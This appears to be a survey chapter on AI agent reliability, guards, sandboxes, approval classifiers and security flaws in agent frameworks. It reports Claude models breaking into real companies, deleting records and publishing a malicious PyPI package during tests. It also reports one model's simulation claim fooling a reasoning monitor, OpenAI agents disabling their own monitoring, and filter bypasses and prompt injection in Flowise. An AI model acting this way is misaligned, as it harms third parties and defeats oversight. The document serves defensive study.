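On longer tasks, a single run can be a poor measure of an agent. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Doubao model was more consistent but no more useful, scoring 0.10 on all three runs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether inconsistency can signal likely errors when nobody knows the right answer. It compared 1,140 traces from six models on 19 tasks. When an agent kept choosing the same tools in the same order, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when its choices varied more. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools made little difference. The link may exist because easy tasks produce both stable choices and right answers, so forcing an agent to use its tools in a fixed order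 wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

Variation between runs also affects comparisons between agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. Many published improvements are only two or three points. According to an analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

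Reliability tends to fall as tasks get longer, as expected if errors compound. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models through 23,392 attempts and found that the average success rate dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Scores fell by about half on software tasks but barely changed on extracting structured data.

### What failed runs have in common

Success rates don't show why an agent fails, so researchers have compared the traces of successful and failed runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two versions of SWE-bench, counting each thought, action and result as a step. Failed runs were longer for all three agents, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite) and 82.5% (OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified).

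The three agents used different models, and Rombaut warns that such studies can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. This weakens comparisons between agents more than comparisons between each agent's own successes and failures. But harder tasks probably lead to both longer runs and more failures, so the extra steps may not cause the failures.

A step limit can't cleanly separate successful runs from failed ones. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands took 54 steps on average when it succeeded and 99 when it failed, but its longest success took 295 steps and its shortest failure took 24. With the newer models in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the number of steps in a run had almost no relation to its score. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had similar average scores, though GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 turns and Opus 5.5 took 160.

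Most failed attempts by agents edited every file that the reference solution changed (72% to 81% on SWE-bench Lite and 59% to 67% on SWE-bench Verified). Successful patches usually changed different functions from the reference solution, so an exact match with the reference is a poor test of whether a patch works.

A second sign of trouble is an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it. Such mismatches are rare but strongly associated with failure. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) reports that they made up 1% of steps in OpenHands's successful runs and 3.5% in its failed ones. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 0% and 4.8%. For RepairAgent, one of ten successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of 30 failed runs. The RepairAgent comparison is weaker than it looks, because there were only ten successes and a longer run has more chances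 to contain a mismatch.

#### Failures between agents

Systems of several agents can fail in further ways. Cemri and colleagues set these out in 2025 in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes how they derived 14 types of failure from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators, who agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports. The types fall into three categories:

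- system design issues, such as losing the conversation history or repeating finished steps
- misalignment between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask about an ambiguous request
- verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result

Early evidence showed that clearer roles and better coordination did not fix the problems by themselves, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), also expected that better models would not be enough.

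Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out diagnostic investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect verification is linked to failure partly by definition, since an agent that approves its own wrong answer has both failed and verified incorrectly.

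The categories also depend on how developers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Three MAST types, including the loss of conversation history, did not apply because these agents have no shared history.

#### Acting before checking

Most benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that issues the right refund by luck still passes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead checked what an agent had established before it acted. To refund a duplicate charge, for example, the agent must first confirm that this charge is a duplicate, that it is still refundable and that the amount is right. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. A program, not a model, applied these rules to 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance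 and healthcare. The study tested five models, each in two harnesses, with three runs per case.

Agents were much better at judging an action than at carrying it out properly. Three configurations faced the same cases in both forms. They were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act. The main fault was acting before they had all the required evidence. In tasks that called for one action, this happened in between 37% and 67% of the runs that included an action. When agents waited for the evidence, nine of the ten configurations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. Some runs counted as failures would have ended with the right refund, so a test of outcomes alone would give higher scores.

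Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents still acted in roughly half of the runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record, the agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. One would expect the opposite if they simply trusted the requester.

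### Bugs in the frameworks

Some failures that look like poor decisions by the model are caused by the library. In one version of Hugging Face's smolagents, a manager agent failed to delegate work because the library's built-in prompt gave an argument's name as `request`, when the code required `task`. A trace would show the model making an incorrect function call, even though it had followed its instructions.

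The example comes from *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026), which classifies 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and smolagents. All the bugs date from before mid-August 2025.

| Cause | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programming mistakes, such as an unhandled case | 52% |
| Faults specific to agents, such as a wrong message format for a particular model | 22% |
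| Wrong or outdated documentation | 12% |
| Conflicts with other software or the operating environment | 11% |
| Mistakes by users | 3% |

Just over half of the bugs caused a crash or an error message, so the developer could see that something was wrong, but others were harder to notice. In 14 cases the framework ignored a user's setting without warning, and in 12 it recorded an incomplete or incorrect trace. One AutoGen log omitted the list of tools offered to the model, so an investigator could not have determined whether the model failed to use an available tool or was never offered it.

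Developers added a test to 44% of the fixes. They did so for 47% of fixes in the layer that connects the framework to models, which had the most bugs, and for 66% in the layer that coordinates agents. Without a test, the same bug can return unnoticed in a later version.

Version changes cause many problems for developers who build on these libraries. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, analysed 1,268 bug reports and code samples from agent developers. Missing or incompatible software versions were the root cause of 14% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 13% of those on GitHub. LlamaIndex alone released more than 140 versions in 2024. Developers can protect themselves by pinning each library to an exact version, but they must then decide when to accept security patches.

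Islam and colleagues also give a rough idea of how often the library is at fault and how often the model is:

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error in the agent's own code | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Problem with a library or its version | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Request for something the model can't do | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Failure to parse the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Library problems were therefore three to seven times as common as model problems in these reports. But the library category includes developers' own mistakes, such as not installing a package. People rarely file a bug report when a model makes a poor choice, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded such failures. Neither study shows what share of an agent's failed runs comes from the library.

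### Seven frameworks with one model

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of failures that came from the harness. It tested seven frameworks on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with default tools and a limit of 100 steps. On the 300 bugs of SWE-bench Lite, OpenHands, SWE-agent, Trae and SE-Agent each repaired about half, while OWL repaired 10%, GPTswarm 5% and AgentOrchestra 3%.

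Yin and colleagues attribute the three low scores to missing patch tools. Without them, the model had to write its changes in the strict format of a patch file, and it often got the format wrong. GPTswarm scored 77% at finding security flaws in blockchain programs, the best of the seven, which fits this explanation because that task required only a written report. But GPTswarm also stops after three rounds, which leaves little time to explore a large codebase, so the patch format may not fully explain its low score.

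### What code can fix and what it can only detect

A malformed patch is the kind of fault that code can remove completely. The model edits the files, and the harness uses a standard tool such as Git to produce the patch. Other faults leave something for the model or a person to get right:

| Fault | What the harness can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A brief network error interrupts a tool call | Repeat the call | The first call may have worked, so the shop pays a refund twice |
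| Arguments have the wrong form | Enforce the schema | The order number may be valid but belong to another customer |
| The agent repeats itself endlessly | Stop it at a limit | The task is unfinished |
| The agent acts before reading a required record | Block the action until it has read the record | The model may misjudge what the record means |
| The agent wrongly reports success | Run an independent test | The bug remains, and the test may miss it |
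| The agent misunderstands the request | Nothing, unless someone has written a check for the intended result | The agent completes the wrong task |

In the first five rows, a developer can test the harness's part with fixed replies. The rest, in the last column, mostly needs repeated runs with the real model. How much a retry helps depends on whether failures are random or recur on the same tasks. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of bugs on the first try, and a check catches 80% of its failures without ever rejecting a good fix. If the failures are random, one retry after each rejection raises the success rate to 90% + 8% × 90%, or 97.2%. If the same 10% of bugs defeat the agent every time, the rate stays at 90%. The check still reduces the share of bugs that the agent wrongly reports as fixed from 10% to 2% on the first try, and the shop can pass the other 8% to a programmer.

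## Permissions, human approval and sandboxes

A guard is code that sits between the model's output and its effect. One kind blocks an action until the agent has read a required record. Coding agents usually have several guards, and each covers different failures.

Suppose the agent in the web shop has fixed the discount bug and starts to tidy up. The project has a folder called `exports` that holds the only copy of last year's invoices. The model mistakes the folder for leftover test output and requests the shell command `rm -rf exports`, which would delete the folder and its contents without a confirmation step.

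### One deletion, six layers

The harness first checks the request against its list of allowed tools. This check only blocks functions outside the list, and this agent has a shell tool that can start almost any program on the machine.

A policy check compares each tool call with written rules, such as one that rejects any command beginning with `rm`. Developers can test the check with fixed model replies. It can miss forms of deletion that the rule's author didn't anticipate, such as a short Python program that deletes a folder.

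If no rule allows or blocks the command, the harness can pause and ask a person before running it. The answer is only useful if that person reads the command and knows what the folder contains. The prompt might show only `rm -rf exports`, without mentioning the invoices in the folder.

An approved command can still run inside a sandbox. If the sandbox makes everything outside the project folder read-only, the command can't damage the shop's database in `/data`, even if the model and the person approving the command both made a mistake. The sandbox doesn't protect `exports`, which is in the project folder, because the agent needs to write there to do its job. The sandbox is therefore enough only if the shop can tolerate losing anything in that folder.

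The harness also writes the command, the approval and the result to a log. The log doesn't prevent damage, but the shop's owner can use it to find out which command removed the invoices, provided that the agent couldn't alter it. Automatic monitoring can detect a problem sooner, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that the action may already have finished by then, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it.

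That leaves rollback, which returns files to an earlier state. Git, the most widely used version-control tool, can restore any file that a developer has committed (saved to the project's history), but nobody committed the invoices. Rollback also can't undo anything that has left the machine, such as a sent email.

For this particular command, then, the invoices survive only if the policy check or the approval step works.

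### Three products and their defaults

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks each action against the user's allow, ask and deny rules, which usually decide what happens. Most file reads and most edits inside the project then proceed without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including `rm -rf exports`. By default, the classifier should block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, including the invoices. When it blocks an action, the main model receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

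Claude Code does not let allow rules approve `rm` commands that it recognises as aimed at the working folder, the user's home folder or a top-level folder such as `/data`. In auto mode, it asks the user in the terminal about such a command and denies it if nobody answers within two minutes.

A user can also type "don't delete anything" into the conversation, and the classifier treats this as a reason to block deletions. The classifier gets this restriction by rereading the conversation at every check, so it can be lost when the harness condenses a long history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a hard guarantee.

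Codex CLI relies more on the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex sandbox by default blocks network access and lets commands write only to the project and temporary folders. Codex runs commands within these limits automatically and asks the user before going beyond them. Based on that description, it could delete `exports` without asking.

Codex recommends these settings only for folders under version control, where someone can probably reverse the agent's changes. For other folders it recommends read-only access. The sandbox also makes Git's own folder read-only, so if a command deleted every other file in the project, the history needed to restore committed files would remain.

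LangGraph is a library rather than a finished agent, and it pauses for approval only where the developer calls a function named `interrupt`. A deletion tool with a pause could look like this:

```
def delete_folder(path):
    answer = interrupt(f"Delete {path}?")
    if answer == "approve":
        remove(path)
```

When the run reaches `interrupt`, LangGraph saves the state with a checkpointer and waits indefinitely. The person's reply becomes the value of `answer`. The pause is inside the tool, so it applies wherever in the graph the model calls `delete_folder`. A developer can also let the person edit the request, for example to correct the path.

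A general error handler around `interrupt` can disable the pause. `interrupt` works by raising an exception, so the handler catches it and the run continues without waiting for approval. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the code. LangChain advises developers to recheck external conditions after a long wait, since someone might have added this year's invoices to the folder between the deletion request and its approval. Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores LangGraph's saved state, but not the deleted folder.

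The same two deletions have different outcomes in different settings:

| Setting | Deleting `exports`, inside the project | Deleting `/data`, outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (default) | The classifier decides | The user has two minutes to approve |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The user decides | The user decides |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` mode | It runs | The user decides |
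| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` mode | It runs | The user has two minutes to approve |
| Codex CLI, version-controlled folder | It runs | The sandbox prevents it unless the user approves |
| Codex CLI, read-only | The user decides | The user decides |
| LangGraph | It runs unless the developer added a pause | It runs unless the developer added a pause |

The Claude Code rows describe terminal sessions with no extra rules. When a script starts Claude Code without setting a mode, the session begins in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

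### What people do with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands that deserve approval. Users do pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though a plan gives them more to change than a single command does.

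Users' settings are further evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any command that starts a particular programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all prompts.

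Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people ceasing to read them.

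The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers rejected six that the classifier would have allowed, so adding a routine human check after the classifier would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of the invoices. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster or less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. These points make the exact figures doubtful, but they can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

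Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the sessions in each mode may have involved different work.

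### Classifiers in place of people

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. gu-log (2026), an online digest, gives Anthropic's results from the launch in March. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

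Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous. At those rates, the classifier would stop eight of the dangerous calls, miss two and block about 40 safe ones. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but about 48 interruptions are far fewer than a person would face if they had to approve every call.

Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions by accepting more false alarms. The launch version worked in two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of the safe calls, which would be about 850 interruptions in the same example. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through.

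Later figures look better, but they come from different tests and don't form a trend. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, its average miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% average includes the attacks Anthropic used, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never received.

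The classifier can judge only from what the harness sends it. Claude Code's own classifier receives the user's messages, the project instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not their results. Leaving out the results makes it harder for text in a file or web page to manipulate the classifier. But the classifier also wouldn't receive a file listing from `exports`, even if the agent had already read the names of the invoices. To partly make up for this, Claude Code runs `git status` before certain destructive commands and tells the classifier whether there is uncommitted work.

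OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, but requests for approval go to the user by default. Auto-review checks only actions that would otherwise need approval, so it would never check the deletion of `exports`. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The company also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox in a sample of its internal traffic from March 2026.

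Anthropic treats people's 97% approval rate as a warning sign, while OpenAI presents a model's 99.1% approval rate as evidence of usability. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests were approved. OpenAI tested safety separately on partly synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in an experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those people were answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts. Someone who reviews one database migration a week has more reason to read it, but the experiment didn't test that.

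### When the filter and the shell disagree

Many agents guard against dangerous commands with a filter that compares the text of each command with a list of dangerous patterns. Ben Simon (2026), in *GuardFall*, a survey published by the security company Adversa AI, explains that such filters fail because a shell such as bash changes the text before executing it. For example, the shell replaces the names of variables with their values, so a command can act on a folder whose name appears nowhere in it. A filter that skips this processing can approve a command that the shell then turns into a deletion.

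SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey of 11 popular agents, of which only one, Continue, blocked every shell injection technique tested. Filters that split a command into its parts did better than those that searched the raw text, but still missed some cases. These agents often run with all of the user's permissions, so a command that the filter misses can reach the user's access keys as well as the project. The survey does not show how often anyone exploits these failures.

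The same problem limits Anthropic's "hard guarantee". A deny rule against `rm` matches the command as written, so whether it works depends on how the model words the command. A deny rule that removes the shell tool altogether avoids this problem. Anthropic says its own check for dangerous deletions can miss some commands and doesn't replace an operating-system control.

Limits enforced by the operating system apply after the shell has processed the command. However the model phrased the command, any program that deletes a file must ask the operating system to do it, and that request names an actual location. If the location is outside the folders where the process may write, the operating system refuses. This check doesn't need to interpret the command's text, so it can't fail by interpreting the text differently from the shell.

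The operating system's limits don't distinguish unwanted deletions in the project from wanted ones, and Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder. A text filter can therefore help catch ordinary mistakes inside the sandbox, as long as nobody relies on it to keep the agent away from everything outside.

### A sandbox with the network left open

A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

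In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

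The harness did not enforce the prompt's statement about internet access. Anthropic also faults the models, which discounted evidence that their targets were real and kept attacking. But a working network block would have stopped the attacks from reaching those companies, whatever the models concluded about their surroundings.

Anthropic later found that another layer, its auto mode classifiers, would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor accepted that claim as true.

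The logs recorded what happened, but Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026, until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

Users can test a sandbox before relying on it. Codex, for example, has a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, so a user can confirm that an attempt to open a network connection fails. Some settings weaken the sandbox by design. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an existing allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A stricter setting prevents these retries. When Codex runs inside a Docker container that prevents its sandbox from working, OpenAI suggests turning the sandbox off and relying on the container. A malicious project can then steal anything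 in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, if the container has network access.

### Keeping the guards out of the agent's reach

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. An agent should not be able to edit its own safeguards, because even a harmless request can lead it to change them.

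Codex enforces this principle through the operating system. In the default sandbox, the project's `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which can contain the agent's settings and skills, are read-only. An agent that tried to give itself network access by editing a settings file there would fail, whatever its reason. The user can remove this protection by starting Codex with full access.

Claude Code relies more on the classifier's judgement. It keeps a list of protected files, including its own settings, and users can't approve changes to them in advance with ordinary allow rules. In auto mode the classifier reviews each change, so it can wrongly allow changes to these files, just as it can wrongly allow other actions. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can write to these files without asking. A settings file inside the project can't turn that mode on, so neither the agent nor the author of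 the project's files can use one to switch off the prompts for the next session.

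## Vulnerabilities in framework code and add-ons

Attackers can bypass an agent's guards through flaws in the software around them. Besides the agent loop, many frameworks contain a web server, a database, a file upload function and a login page. These parts have the same flaws that such software has had for decades. For example, a function may run without checking who called it, or the upload function may save a file outside its intended folder. An attacker can usually exploit these flaws without influencing the model, so a better model or prompt won't fix them.

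Vulnerabilities in agent frameworks and their add-ons tend to have worse consequences than those in other software. Suppose the web shop puts its agent on a server that staff reach through a browser. A faulty login check in the shop's photo gallery might let a stranger see unpublished photos. The same fault on the agent's server could let a stranger run programs there, because the server is designed to run Python. The server also holds the key to the shop's account with the model provider and the password to its order database, which the agent needs to work.

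*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a study by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, lists computing power and stored keys among the things that attract attackers to these servers. It adds that people are adopting AI products very quickly and that new products often neglect basic security. Its main example is Langflow, an open-source tool that IBM acquired, in which developers build an agent by connecting boxes on a screen. Langflow lets outsiders try an agent over the internet, so its servers are more likely to be publicly reachable.

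### The Langflow code checker

A box in Langflow can contain the developer's own Python. The server has a function that checks this code, which it did by executing it. In early versions, anyone who could reach the server could use this function without logging in, and so could run their own code on the server.

VulnCheck's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) is this flaw's record in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai with finding it. Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a login. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, the release notes listed the change as "auth current user on code validation" and didn't mention a major vulnerability. Horizon3.ai published a detailed account of the flaw on April 9, 2025, and the Center recorded its first probe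 for it the next day. On May 5, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

In July 2026, IBM disclosed two more flaws in versions up to 1.10.0. The earlier fix had changed who could use the code checker, but according to IBM's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), the checker still ran whatever a logged-in user submitted, with no sandbox and all the privileges of the server process. The other flaw, covered in Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), was in automatic login, which was on by default and gave an administrator's session to anyone on the network who requested one.

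Automatic login is convenient on a developer's own laptop, where nobody else can reach the server. On a public server, it made the login requirement from 2025 useless. The combination of the two flaws is tracked as CVE-2026-9198, and CISA listed it as exploited on August 4, 2026. A reviewer who read only the code checker would have found a login requirement and might have stopped there. Finding the problem required reading the checker, the login code and the default setting together.

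The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, had reported trouble with the checker long before. In July 2025 it told Langflow that strangers could still run code through the checker. It asked for an update in September and for the fix in October. In January 2026 it published the flaw, CVE-2026-0768, as a "0-day", a label for flaws disclosed before a fix is available. Its advisory, *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), suggested only one protection, which was to restrict access to Langflow.

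Attackers took more than seven months to exploit this Langflow flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) dates the first known exploitation to August 29, 2026. Within days, VulnCheck had recorded over 360 attempts on its decoy servers, many of them searching for secret keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. On September 1, Langflow released stricter code checks and, in version 1.12.0, an optional sandbox. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* warned that Langflow's developers had not confirmed that these changes fixed the flaw. The official record lists only version 1.4.2 as affected, so people running later versions can't tell from it whether they are vulnerable.

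On October 28, 2026, IBM published a bulletin with two more Langflow flaws rated 9.8, both exploitable without an account. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM called one of them "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, identifies it as CVE-2026-93680 and explains that earlier fixes shortened sessions but still issued them to people without accounts. The other flaw, CVE-2026-110186, lets attackers run code through the list of tools that Langflow offers over MCP. Version 1.13.0 fixes both and turns automatic login off by default.

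| Flaw | Severity | Made public | What was wrong | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | April 2025 | The code checker needed no login | Listed by CISA in May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9.8 | January 2026 | Strangers could still run code through the checker | From August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | By August 2026 | Automatic login opened the checker to anyone | Listed by CISA in August 2026 |
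| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | October 2026 | The repair of automatic login was incomplete | None reported by early November |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | October 2026 | Strangers could run code through the MCP tool list | None reported by early November |

IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* describes another incomplete repair, in the code that decides who may use a project's MCP tools. When a certain MCP feature was on, callers without credentials could get superuser rights on the system.

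These repairs mostly closed particular routes to a server function that runs submitted Python with the server's own privileges. While the function works that way, any new route to it is likely to be another critical flaw. The sandbox, which operators have to switch on, addresses the cause more directly because it limits what the code can do however it arrived.

Version 1.13.0 also has flaws. On December 3, IBM published one, rated 8.8, that lets a logged-in attacker read or alter information without permission. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) advises users to install version 1.13.1 or later.

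### What attackers did with the servers

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited. By late August it had recorded 11 more, and CVE-2026-0768 then brought the total to 13. The company runs real, deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the flaws. This count is a poor measure of how many companies were hit, because one automated program can attack the same decoy many times. The researchers also found hundreds of other Langflow servers on the internet that were still vulnerable.

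Two of the attacks on decoys show what a break-in can lead to. On May 12, 2026, VulnCheck started one decoy with automatic login enabled, and an attacker broke in eight days later. Over the next ten days, the attacker installed remote-access software and then ran a program that searched the machine for credentials for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to an outside server.

The other attacker got in on April 22 through the 2025 flaw, a year after it was fixed. This attacker mined cryptocurrency on the server, turned off its audit log on June 10, and later searched for more targets from there. An investigator relying on that log would know little about what happened after June 10, but a copy of the log on another machine could at least show when logging stopped.

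According to Reiter and colleagues, the attackers in both cases ran their own programs on the server, so neither attack depended on the model's judgement. A prompt telling the agent to protect passwords would have made no difference.

### Generated code in Flowise

One critical flaw in Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, did involve the model. Flowise's CSV Agent answers questions about tables, such as the web shop's list of orders. The model writes a short Python program to work out the answer, and Flowise checks the program against a blocklist of forbidden patterns before the server runs it.

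Debian's *CVE-2026-70477* describes a prompt injection flaw in Flowise. An attacker could send text that led the model to write malicious Python. This code could get past the blocklist, and Flowise then ran it without a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) rates the flaw 9.5.

A model that refused suspicious requests more often might be less likely to write the harmful program, but a sandbox with no network access and no credentials would limit the damage even if the model wrote it every time. The program couldn't send the shop's database password to a stranger, though it could still return a wrong total for the orders.

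The same part of Flowise had a very similar flaw in April 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) records it in version 3.0.13 and notes that attackers needed no account. Securityv0's *Flowise CSV Agent RCE* (2026) gives version 3.1.0 as the fix. The Zero Day Initiative then found the later flaw in version 3.1.1, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026). Flowise fixed that one in 3.1.3.

Blocklists fail here because the people who write them can't foresee every harmful form a program can take. Shell filters in coding agents fail for much the same reason. Langflow had similar trouble with its built-in assistant, which writes Python for users. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reports weaknesses in how Langflow scans that code. The October bulletin includes another such flaw, rated 8.8, which let a user with few privileges get the assistant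 to produce code that ran operating-system commands.

An allowlist, which permits only named operations, is easier to defend. The shop could allow the CSV Agent only to filter, sort and add. This would make the agent less useful, since the main reason to let a model write Python is to avoid listing the operations in advance.

### Saved data in LangGraph

A flaw in LangChain's LangGraph library involved deserialization, the step that turns a checkpoint's stored data back into Python objects so that a run can resume. Deserializing numbers and text is harmless, but some formats also let the data specify which kinds of object to build, and building certain objects runs code.

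LangGraph loaded checkpoints without enough safeguards, so a false checkpoint could make it run an attacker's code (CVE-2026-28277). *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack*, thenote.app's summary of a press report, describes how an attacker could supply such a checkpoint through a second flaw, in the component that keeps checkpoints in a SQLite database. Fixes were available, and nobody had reported an attack, although a public demonstration existed.

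Langflow had a related problem in data it cached on disk. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow Disk Cache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists a report in the summer of 2025 and publication in January 2026 without a fix, the same timing as for the code checker.

Developers who use checkpoints also have to protect the storage that holds them. In the web shop, a checkpoint might record that a person has approved a refund. Anyone who could alter the checkpoint might be able to fake the approval, even if the code that loads it were safe.

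| Flaw | Where the harmful code comes from | Does the model take part? | What would prevent or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow's code checker | The attacker submits it | No | A login check that nothing bypasses, and a sandbox |
| Flowise's CSV Agent | The model writes it after reading the attacker's text | Yes | A sandbox without network access or credentials |
| LangGraph's checkpoints | The program loads it from altered data | No | Loading only simple data types, and limiting who can write to the store |

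### Packages, MCP servers and skills

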